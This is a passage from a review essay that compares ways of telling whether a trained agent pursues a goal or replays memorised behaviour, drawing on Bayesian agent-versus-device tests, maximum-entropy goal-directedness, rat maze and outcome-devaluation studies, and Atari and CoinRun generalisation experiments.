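To check the definition, they imagined a policy trained to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a grid, and considered three ways it could generalise. A robust policy reaches the goal wherever the goal is and wherever the run begins. A misgeneralising policy goes to where the goal used to be. A memorising policy follows the route it learned and moves randomly anywhere else. They scripted runs of each policy on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were every accessible cell and the intended goal, wherever it moved.

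| Run | −ln A | −ln D | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Robust policy, goal moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralising policy, goal moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Stored route, start moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The last probability follows from the two figures beside it. With A = e⁻⁷² and D = e⁻⁶⁹, A / (A + D) is 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of 2.63 between the exponents instead of 3, and rounding would explain the difference if 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers. The same calculation for the first row gives 0.9999997, so the printed 0.9999 is too low.

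The first row matters most for telling goal pursuit from memorised success. In training, all three policies take a shortest path to the goal, and that path has the same probability whether the policy worked it out or stored it. The memoriser therefore also gets a P(agent) of 0.9999 on the route it memorised, and the test separates it from the other two only after someone moves the start. P(agent) is always the same for the robust policy and the misgeneralising one, so telling them apart requires the reward, or the posterior over goals, which shows where each policy was heading.

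Even the 0.0674 is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. The script for the failing policy makes it move randomly for 50 steps, unless it crosses the stored route, which it then follows to the goal. Guessing fifty random moves scores 69.3, and the devices score 69, so they do about as well as guessing. As with the random triangle, the test has not found a table that explains the behaviour, and the goals just predict it slightly worse than chance.

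A memoriser that replays its stored moves open-loop from a new start will take a shortest path to some other cell, provided no wall gets in the way. Since every accessible cell is on the list of possible goals, a single such run looks like competent pursuit of that cell, and the definition would count it as goal misgeneralisation. An observer could avoid this mistake by scoring several runs from different starts together and requiring one goal to explain them all, because the replayed route ends in a different cell for each start.

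### Which tables count as devices

The appendix to Langosco and colleagues' work shows that their devices detect only whether the cell in front of them is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and not their own position. The devices therefore do not include a table that assigns a move to each cell, such as "in this cell, go up", although that is the most obvious way to store a route.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Take the 10-by-10 grid from the previous section, with the goal in the top right corner. A policy starts five columns to the left and five rows below, and in ten successive runs it goes right, right, up, right, up, up, up, right, right, up. This is a shortest path, and at each of the first nine steps there were two equally good moves. Orseau and colleagues' formulas, with all 100 cells as possible goals, give these costs for the ten runs together:

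| Explanation | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Agent | 71.6 |
| Device that perceives the cell it faces and its last move | 81.5 |
| Device that perceives its position | 56.6 |

If a device's only inputs are the cell it faces and its last move, the odds are about 19,000 to one that the policy is an agent. With position as the input instead, the odds are about three million to one that it is a device. The position table does well because the policy repeats the same move on all ten visits to a given cell, and the table assigns each of the ten cells' sequences of moves a probability of 1/286. The agent description assigns a probability of only 1/2 to the move made at each of the 90 ties, because it doesn't predict that the policy will always break ties the same way.

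The second verdict isn't reliable either. A trained network that really was heading for the corner might also break ties the same way every time, making its ten runs identical. A visit to a new cell would distinguish pursuit of the goal from use of a position table. The table can only guess there, for a penalty of 1.39, while the penalty for the goal is at most 0.69, and zero where only one move is best. Once the runs have covered the whole grid, the table has an entry for every cell, so more runs to the same corner add no evidence of this kind. To get more, the experimenter has to move the goal or change the walls.

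Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible device by using a Solomonoff prior, which gives each computer program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. One of those programs is a planner, and adding a goal to it turns any agent into a device that is longer by a fixed amount. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed that amount, however long the observer watches. A speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, weakens this effect but creates the opposite problem. Agents are not penalised for the computation they use to plan, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising longer goals more heavily, for example by doubling their length in the formula. They do not derive the size of the correction, so close cases would depend on the observer's choice.

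Langosco and colleagues concede that their definition is hard to use in practice because a sensible prior over goals is difficult to write down and the calculation soon becomes intractable as environments grow.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying each system as an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

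The calculation starts from a utility function U. Agents with this goal may differ in competence, so for each average utility that some policy can attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy, the one whose choices are least predictable among those that attain it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the resulting policy π_β chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of that action), where β measures competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimum. A negative β describes a system that tends to do what is worst for U.

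The score of an actual policy π is the predictive success of whichever β fits it best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions and the average is over what π actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best fit is β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. The maximum score for one choice between two actions is 0.69. A mouse that always gets the cheese reaches this maximum, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because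 its behaviour is just as predictable from U.

The example also shows what happens to a stored response. Suppose a mouse has learned only to go left.

| Mouse | Cheese equally often on either side | Cheese always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

MEG compares behaviour only with a random baseline, not with a table of responses, so any memorised behaviour that happens to be optimal looks like goal pursuit until conditions change. If the cheese was always on the left in training, the mouse that has memorised one move gets the maximum score there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour in the situations a system actually meets, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early move takes one of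 them to another part of the environment.

They suggest measuring MEG under interventions as a remedy. An earlier definition they discuss already uses interventions, since it counts a system as an agent if it adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. But someone has to label which variables are mechanisms, and in the mouse example the same causal model contains an agent under one labelling and none under another. The abstract of *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions, to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

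Some properties of MEG are easier to defend. Multiplying U by a non-zero constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, and the score is zero if the system cannot affect U. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions because a longer task can provide more evidence, so a score of 6 on a long task may indicate less consistent behaviour than a score of 3 on a short one.

### When nobody knows the goal

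An observer who suspects that a system has a goal, but doesn't know which one, can choose some target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utility functions need checking: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and indifference.

For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and improve it in steps. At each step, the program calculates the soft-optimal policy for the current utility function and compares its average utility with that of the real system. If the real system does better, the program raises β. It also adjusts the network to raise the utility of states that the real system visits more often than the soft-optimal policy does. This search can stop before it reaches the maximum, so its result is a lower bound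 on the true score.

The target variables have to exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the observer can use Armstrong and Mindermann's method and choose a reward for following that policy. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system is actually pursuing.

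A high score for a variable also does not show that the system pursues it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. If the parcel robot's goal is to please the accounts department, and it can do so only by getting parcels there, it will score at least as high for delivering parcels as for pleasing the department.

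MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it one cell upward. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10 and every other cell −1.

In one experiment, the policy took a non-optimal action with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the known reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score with an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At 0.9 both were below 0.1. The known-reward score is surprisingly low even at ε = 0.1, given that optimal policies in the other experiment scored between 16.8 and 37.8. This is probably because the entropy model treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as much rarer than those that lose little, whereas this policy makes both without regard to the reward lost. Orseau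 and colleagues assume random slips of this kind, so the two tests model imperfect agents differently.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one cell to as many as four, and used an optimal policy each time. The known-reward scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. When many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for the goal. The unknown-goal scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal cells and so looked strongly directed towards those cells alone. For the one-cell goal, the unknown-goal score was 34.3, below the known-reward score of 37.8, presumably because the search missed the best utility function.

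The nearest-cell result matters for anyone looking for a trained system's behavioural goal, because they can settle on a goal that is narrower than the reward but fits the system's behaviour so far perfectly well.

### Closeness to trained policies

A weak chess player's mistakes are rarely random slips, and adamShimi (2020) argues in the blog post *Focus* that measures of goal pursuit should allow for this. The Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped trying to win.

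The proposal is to compare a system with policies that reinforcement learning produces for a given goal. The observer gives a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, trains policies on that reward, and keeps the half-trained ones as well as the finished ones. The closer the system is to any one of these policies, the higher its *focus* on the goal. Closeness could be measured, for example, as the share of situations in which both choose the same action. A half-trained Go program would then count as fully focused on winning.

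As adamShimi points out, some minimum amount of training is necessary, because an untrained policy could be anything. Trivial goals also need a penalty, since every policy is optimal if all states count as success. In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah objected that reinforcement learning tends to generalise badly, whereas he considers generalisation a key feature of goal-directedness. Simple tabular methods, which store a separate value for each situation, do not generalise at all.

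Because of that objection, focus cannot distinguish goal pursuit from memorisation. A policy that has memorised one route is a normal product of training on a fixed start and goal, so it belongs to the reference set and has maximum focus. Another commenter, Joe Collman, suggested fixing this by defining the goal across many environments, training separate policies in each, and scoring the system by its worst match. A memorised route would then score badly wherever the route no longer worked.

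Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a ratio of probabilities instead of a distance. The ratio measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. They trained a classifier to estimate this in 10,000 small random environments, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed where it was, and goal-directed policies did so less often. But the comparison is again with a random policy, and a memorised route is also far from random. Of the measures in this section, only the agents-and-devices test compares the goal with tables that could have learned something, and even that test restricts the tables.

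### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Much of their argument concerns the example of a mouse and some cheese. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, because the stone cannot move.

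Cases where the system cannot affect the outcome cause little trouble for these tests. MEG gives them a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie, but a tie at zero is the right result for a measure of evidence. The Bayesian test also finds no evidence of a goal in these cases. If all four moves are equally good for a goal, the agent description gives each a probability of at most one in four, which is no better than guessing. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses the problem explicitly by placing a policy's chance of success on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best, and treating the evidence as insufficient when the gap between those two is small. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such problems as fixable, and mention *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures a system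 against what its own capabilities would allow.

A mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes is harder to classify. Whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on whether the observer treats the different ways of getting there as different outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues concede this choice-of-variables problem, and the Bayesian test has it too, because someone has to write the list of goals.

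A more serious difficulty for both tests is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within the hour. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. In Orseau and colleagues' maze the balloons never move, so an observer can't tell from any run whether the triangle is heading for the magenta balloon or for the cell that the balloon occupies. Experiments can separate any two goals that would lead to different choices, but only if the observer has thought of both.

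How finely the goal is specified matters less, though, for deciding whether a system has memorised its successes. An observer who blocks the mouse's usual route can rule out a stored sequence of turns without knowing exactly which goal the mouse has. Predicting what the mouse will do when someone offers it a different cheese requires knowing the goal more exactly.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice becomes hard to compute if each mouse's best move depends on what the other is about to do. The observer then has to model each mouse's expectations about the other, and the computation needed to solve the resulting game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The Bayesian test has the same difficulty, and Langosco and colleagues say that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework. An observer can still treat the second mouse as part of the environment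 if its policy is fixed, but not if it adapts to the first.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be hard to read, at least for these classifiers. The result has less bearing on Xu and Rivera's language-model experiments, which used internal activations, and none on tests that use only behaviour.

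Their main conclusion is that such measures describe the fit between a system and an observer's model of it. Orseau and colleagues would accept this, since they call their probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tries to avoid comparing predictions by checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. The observer must still propose a decision problem for the system to be solving.

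The answers depend on the observer, but they are not arbitrary. Two people who agree on the lists of goals and devices will calculate the same odds from the same run. If they disagree, they can look for a new situation in which their explanations predict different moves. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures in this way, provided people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to study systems in realistic simulations with other agents, watching how behaviour develops without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that there is also a convincing objection to this approach, because people's uses of AI systems keep changing and a simulation built around today's uses may not cover later ones.

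## Animal experiments that separate goals from habits

Psychologists asked this question about rats long before there were artificial agents to test. A rat that runs a maze without a wrong turn may know where the food is, or it may have learned a series of movements. Early experimenters tried to find out which by altering the maze after the rat had learned it.

*The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936) describes a case of replay. In 1908, Carr and Watson trained rats in a maze with long parallel alleys, then removed the middle section, which shortened the alleys but kept the turns in the same order. The rats tended to run too far and hit the end walls. Carr and Watson concluded that rats learn mazes mainly through kinaesthesis, the sense of their own movements.

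Other results in Curtis's survey don't fit that conclusion well. When Watson put trained rats into a maze at places other than the usual entrance, they immediately headed the right way to the food in 60% of cases. In 1915, Vincent lowered the side walls of a maze, and her rats had to relearn it even though every distance and turn was unchanged. Rats that were only replaying movements should have been able to carry on as before.

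In 1930, D. A. Macfarlane changed the movements rats needed to get through a maze they had already learned. Some had learned it by running and now had to swim, while others had learned it by swimming and now had to run. After a brief disturbance they mostly kept to the correct route, so they can't have learned just a chain of muscle movements. But they could still have learned a stored response such as "go left at this junction", which works for both running and swimming. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the correct turns never changed.

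### New paths to the same place

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) changed the rats' route to food. Edward Tolman theorised that rats learn to expect food at a place. He and his co-authors admitted that in earlier versions of the theory, "this rat expects food at L" meant little more than "this rat will run down the path it was trained on", which their opponents also believed. They therefore adopted a stricter definition, under which a rat expects food at L if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight to L.

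Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table, enter an alley, turn left, right and right again, and run down a long path to the food. After five complete runs, each rat found the alley blocked and a fan of new paths around the table, 12 of them full length. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took path 6. An even spread over the 12 paths would have put four or five rats on each. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the old route.

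One objection is that the rats may simply have run towards the light, since the only lamp in the room stood just behind the food. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light came from nearly the same angle on paths 5 and 7, which only five rats chose in total.

The larger problem is that other researchers have rarely been able to repeat the result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. The animals or people preferred the shortcut in 17% of the experiments, preferred a path next to the blocked one in 32%, and had no preference in 26%. Two groups that closely copied the original apparatus and training schedule found no shortcutting. Several groups also moved the lamp, and their rats hardly ever headed for it, so attraction to the light probably isn't the explanation either. Duvelle and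 Grieves list other oddities, such as letting rats that chose one of six shorter paths choose again, but find none that accounts for the difference.

The failed replications are good evidence that rats do not reliably take the shortcut, but weaker evidence that the rats were not pursuing food. A rat may want the food without knowing the direct route to it. It may also be frightened by the new apparatus, or more interested in exploring it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze and also asked them to point to the goal. Duvelle and Grieves note that the group that took the shortcut most often pointed no more accurately than the others. People can evidently know where a goal is without choosing the path that leads straight to it.

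A simpler experiment changes the starting point. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a plus-shaped maze in which a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat could learn either to go to that place or to turn right. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. It turns left if it has learned the place, but turns right, into the east arm, if it has learned the response.

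Which kind of learning rats use depends on the conditions, though researchers argued for years about which was natural to them. After a little training most rats go to the place, and after a lot most repeat the turn. Plain surroundings and stress also favour the turn. In one study that Goodman cites, rats didn't shift to the turn if they had to do a memory task at the same time. A rat can therefore switch from one kind of learning to the other in the same maze while its training performance looks the same.

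Even a rat that goes to the right place from every starting point may have learned only to go to that place. An experimenter has to change the food to find out whether the rat goes there for it.

### Making the food unattractive

The standard method is *outcome devaluation*:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food.
2. Make the food unattractive without letting the rat press the lever. The experimenter can let it eat until it is full, or give it the food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
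3. Give the lever back, deliver no food, and count the presses. Compare them with those of rats that still like the food.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013), for example, rats received 40 free rewards on each of three days, followed by lithium chloride or harmless saline. The experimenters then tested the rats for ten minutes without food. The next day, they let the rats earn the food again for 15 minutes to check that the aversion had formed.

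A rat that presses less in step 3 has never pressed the lever and received food it disliked. It must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. If the lever still delivered food, the rat could learn to stop just from the unpleasant result of each press. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others when presses produced no food, but pressed less once presses produced food again. The second test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the rats had been pressing to get the food.

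*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) also had to rule out the possibility that nausea makes rats press less in general. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another without having to press. Some were then made averse to the earned food and others to the free food. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Since both groups had been made ill, the difference must have come from the link between the lever and the food it produced.

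Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, varied the length of training. One group of rats made 100 rewarded lever presses and another made 500, and some rats in each group acquired an aversion to the food. After 100 presses, the aversion reduced pressing. After 500, it made no clear difference, and the rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this behaviour a *habit*, and usually explain it by saying that repetition strengthens a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it.

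### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training had the same effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times, twice by repeating the 2009 experiment, and failed each time.

| Task and devaluation | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
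|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock; one wrist is then disconnected | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise; one earpiece then comes off | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins; some coins then cost points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos; then eat one of them until full | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
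| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn; then eat one of them until full | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In all five experiments, participants responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably change by how much. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the other. In the noise experiment, the group with the most training was, if anything, more flexible than the group with the middle amount. For the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. The first two were less conclusive.

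These results don't show that people have no habits. Participants in both snack experiments still pressed quite often for the food they had just eaten their fill of. Three days of training may be too short, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form. The rats also had only one lever, while the people switched between two responses. Rats that learn with a choice of responses stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The people in the snack experiments had also been told they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more.

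*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found more habitual behaviour after longer training on a phone game. But the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. The amount of repetition is therefore a poor guide to whether a person's behaviour has become a habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that *contingency degradation*, a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, also fails to reveal habits.

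Any failure to respond to devaluation is also hard to interpret, because someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit, or an ordinary habit and weak control over it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on these tests, and De Wit and colleagues think weak control is the better explanation.

### Stored action values

Failing the test is also compatible with having stored no cases at all. Model-free reinforcement learning shows how. Suppose a learner keeps a single number Q for pressing the lever, its estimate of how much reward a press brings. After each press it moves the number a little towards the reward r it has just received:

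Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.1, a starting value of 0 and a reward of 1 for each pellet, Q reaches 0.96 after 30 presses. The learner now presses readily, but it has no record of any particular press. Nor does it have a record of what the reward was, because pellets and sugar water worth the same amount would have produced the same number.

If the pellets now become unpleasant, so that each is worth −1, Q stays the same at first because it changes only after a press. In a test without food, ten presses lower Q to 0.33, whether or not the learner still likes pellets. If the lever delivers pellets during the test, ten presses lower Q to −0.32 in the learner that dislikes them and leave it near 1 in the learner that still likes them. *Stimulus control of habits* reported the same pattern, with a difference appearing only once the food came back.

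A model-based learner would store the fact that pressing the lever produces a pellet separately from the pellet's value. When that value falls to −1, the value the learner calculates for pressing also falls to −1, even before it presses the lever again.

Stored values can be much more flexible than stored routes. In a maze, the learner keeps a value for each direction at each junction and updates it using any reward on the way and the best value at the next junction. Suppose it has often run from junction B to the food. An experimenter then lets it walk from a new junction, D, to B a few times, removing it at B each time. The value of going from D to B rises because B has a high value. The learner can now run from D all the way to the food, although none of its earlier runs from D ended in food. A system that could only replay complete successful runs could not do this. Yet if the food became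 unpleasant, the learner would still run to it.

It is doubtful that human habits work like this. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that used a separate task to estimate how much people relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning were more sensitive to devaluation, as expected, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to sensitivity. In the phone experiment, people who relied more on model-free learning actually tended to be more goal-directed. But the argument about what the test can prove doesn't depend on how people form habits, because it needs only one kind of learner that fails the test without having memorised cases.

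### Moving a goal and devaluing it

As with the parcel robot, moving the food tests whether the animal's behaviour follows it, while devaluing the food tests whether the behaviour depends on how much the animal currently values it. Researchers have since moved the goals of trained agents in the same way.

An animal can pass either test and fail the other. An animal that has learned to approach anything that smells of cheese will follow the cheese to a new corner, but may keep approaching it after cheese has made it ill. A rat that would stop pressing a lever if the pellets made it ill passes the devaluation test. But if the experimenter secretly connects the pellets to a second lever, the same rat will keep pressing the first until it discovers the change. This failure isn't evidence of a habit, because the rat doesn't know where the food now comes from.

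Devaluation is harder to carry out on an artificial agent. A rat still has likes and dislikes after training, so an experimenter can change them without involving the lever. Many trained networks receive reward only during training and have fixed weights afterwards, so there may be nothing left to devalue. Shah's reversed winning condition works as a devaluation only for a program that takes the rules as input. For other systems, the experimenter needs an input that could signal that the outcome is no longer wanted, and must also show that the agent understands it. Otherwise, the agent may persist only because it has not registered the change.

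## Game-playing programs that store winning moves

Experimenters cannot easily devalue a trained network's reward, but they can interfere with its controls. Researchers began doing this with Atari games after finding that programs could score well in them from memory alone. The Arcade Learning Environment, a popular testing platform, runs dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, and the platform starts each game in the same state, so the same actions always lead to the same result. A program that finds one good sequence of actions can repeat its score indefinitely by replaying the sequence open-loop, without using any input from the screen.

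### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute that exploits this deliberately. It records every game it plays in a tree. Each point in the tree is a complete history, meaning all the actions and screens since the game began, and each branch is an action the program has tried from there. When a game ends, the Brute works back from the last action to the first and updates the value of each:

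value of an action = points it earned at once + highest value among the actions recorded after it.

Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. In a deterministic game, the value of a tried action is therefore a score that the Brute can certainly get again, though a better one may exist. The Brute nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Occasionally it tries a random one, but less often at points it has visited many times.

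If the first game earns 200 points, the Brute mostly repeats it. If a random action at step 40 then leads to a total of 260, the Brute will repeat the first 39 actions, the new one and all the actions that followed. This works fairly well because, in most Atari games, changing a single action seldom ruins a good run.

The Brute chooses actions for the score they lead to, but only from sequences it has already tried. It cannot join the start of one run to the end of another that passed through the same screen, because the two histories are separate points in the tree. The maze learner in the previous section could combine runs in this way because it stored a value for each direction at each junction.

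Some of the same researchers had reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues tested five games with a different evaluation method, and the Brute had the highest score in two of them.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions* to separate memorisers from programs that respond to the game. At every frame, there is a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of using the one the program has just chosen.

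This barely affects a player who watches the screen, because a new action takes effect only a third of a frame late on average, or about six thousandths of a second. But it can ruin a replayed sequence. The chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and one late frame can produce a screen that is not in the Brute's tree.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods. Sarsa(λ) estimates the value of each action from hand-designed features of the screen, while DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate it from the pixels. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training, after 50 million frames.

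| Game | Brute: normal | Brute: sticky | Sarsa(λ): normal | Sarsa(λ): sticky | DQN: normal | DQN: sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

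In Asterix, the Brute loses 96% of its score and DQN loses 11%. In Space Invaders, the Brute falls from twice DQN's score to about a fifth of it.

The table compares learning methods rather than finished policies, because each program also trained with sticky actions before getting its sticky score. It shows that DQN can learn without determinism, but not that a network it trained in the deterministic game would have coped with added noise. A network can receive the screen without using it, and researchers have found some that ignore their input. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that is closer to a perturbation test. Networks evolved without noise did much worse once mild noise was added, while networks evolved with noise held up better but scored lower in the deterministic games.

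Random starting positions are a weaker test. In one common method, the program does nothing for a random number of steps, up to some limit, at the start of each game. If the limit is 30, there are 31 possible starts, and the game is still deterministic after each one, so a program like the Brute can store a good run for each. Starting from positions that human players reached has the same weakness if the list of positions is short. The new start in the plus-shaped maze was informative because the rat had never run from there, whereas a program can store a good run for a start that recurs throughout training.

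Exploiting determinism still works in games that are deterministic. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program, built without training, for the preview version of a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The program records each distinct screen and where each action led, then takes the shortest known route to an action it hasn't tried. In its full runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. Because it stores screens instead of whole histories, it can combine pieces of different runs, so it has a simple world model and plans with it. But it plans only to reach untried actions, and it wins when one of them happens to complete the level. Rudakov and colleagues expect it to fail if the games become random.

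### How many levels it takes

Noise makes exact repetition impossible, but an agent that always plays the same game still meets nearly the same situations. The alternative is to train on some levels and test on others. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants. The researchers trained agents for the same number of steps on different numbers of levels, and these are the success rates for the larger of their two main networks:

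| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new level every time | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The training scores hardly change, so they don't show that the first agent fails a third of new levels. The smaller network scored 99.5% on its 100 training levels but only 91% when every training level was new, so mastering a hundred particular levels was evidently easier for it than learning to play the game.

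The number of levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the gap closed only at about 128,000 levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first, much as Atari games do. The agents became competent at the early levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

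In CoinRun, random actions during training improved success on new levels more than any of the standard techniques against overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues tried. But the same paper cites maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorisation. Noise moves the agent around within a level without changing the level, so the agent may still encounter few enough situations to memorise them.

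Agents trained on more levels also need enough practice on each one. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on between 100 and 50,000 levels of Super Mario Bros and tested them on 1,000 others, counting a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. With more training levels, the share of test levels won rose from 9% to 65% for an agent rewarded only for progress and finishing, and from 20% to 86% for one also rewarded for collecting coins and power-ups. A third agent, with extra reward for killing enemies, won 82% after training on 10,000 levels but only 68% after training on 50,000. Total training time was the same for every agent, so more levels meant less practice on each, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that the third agent needed more.

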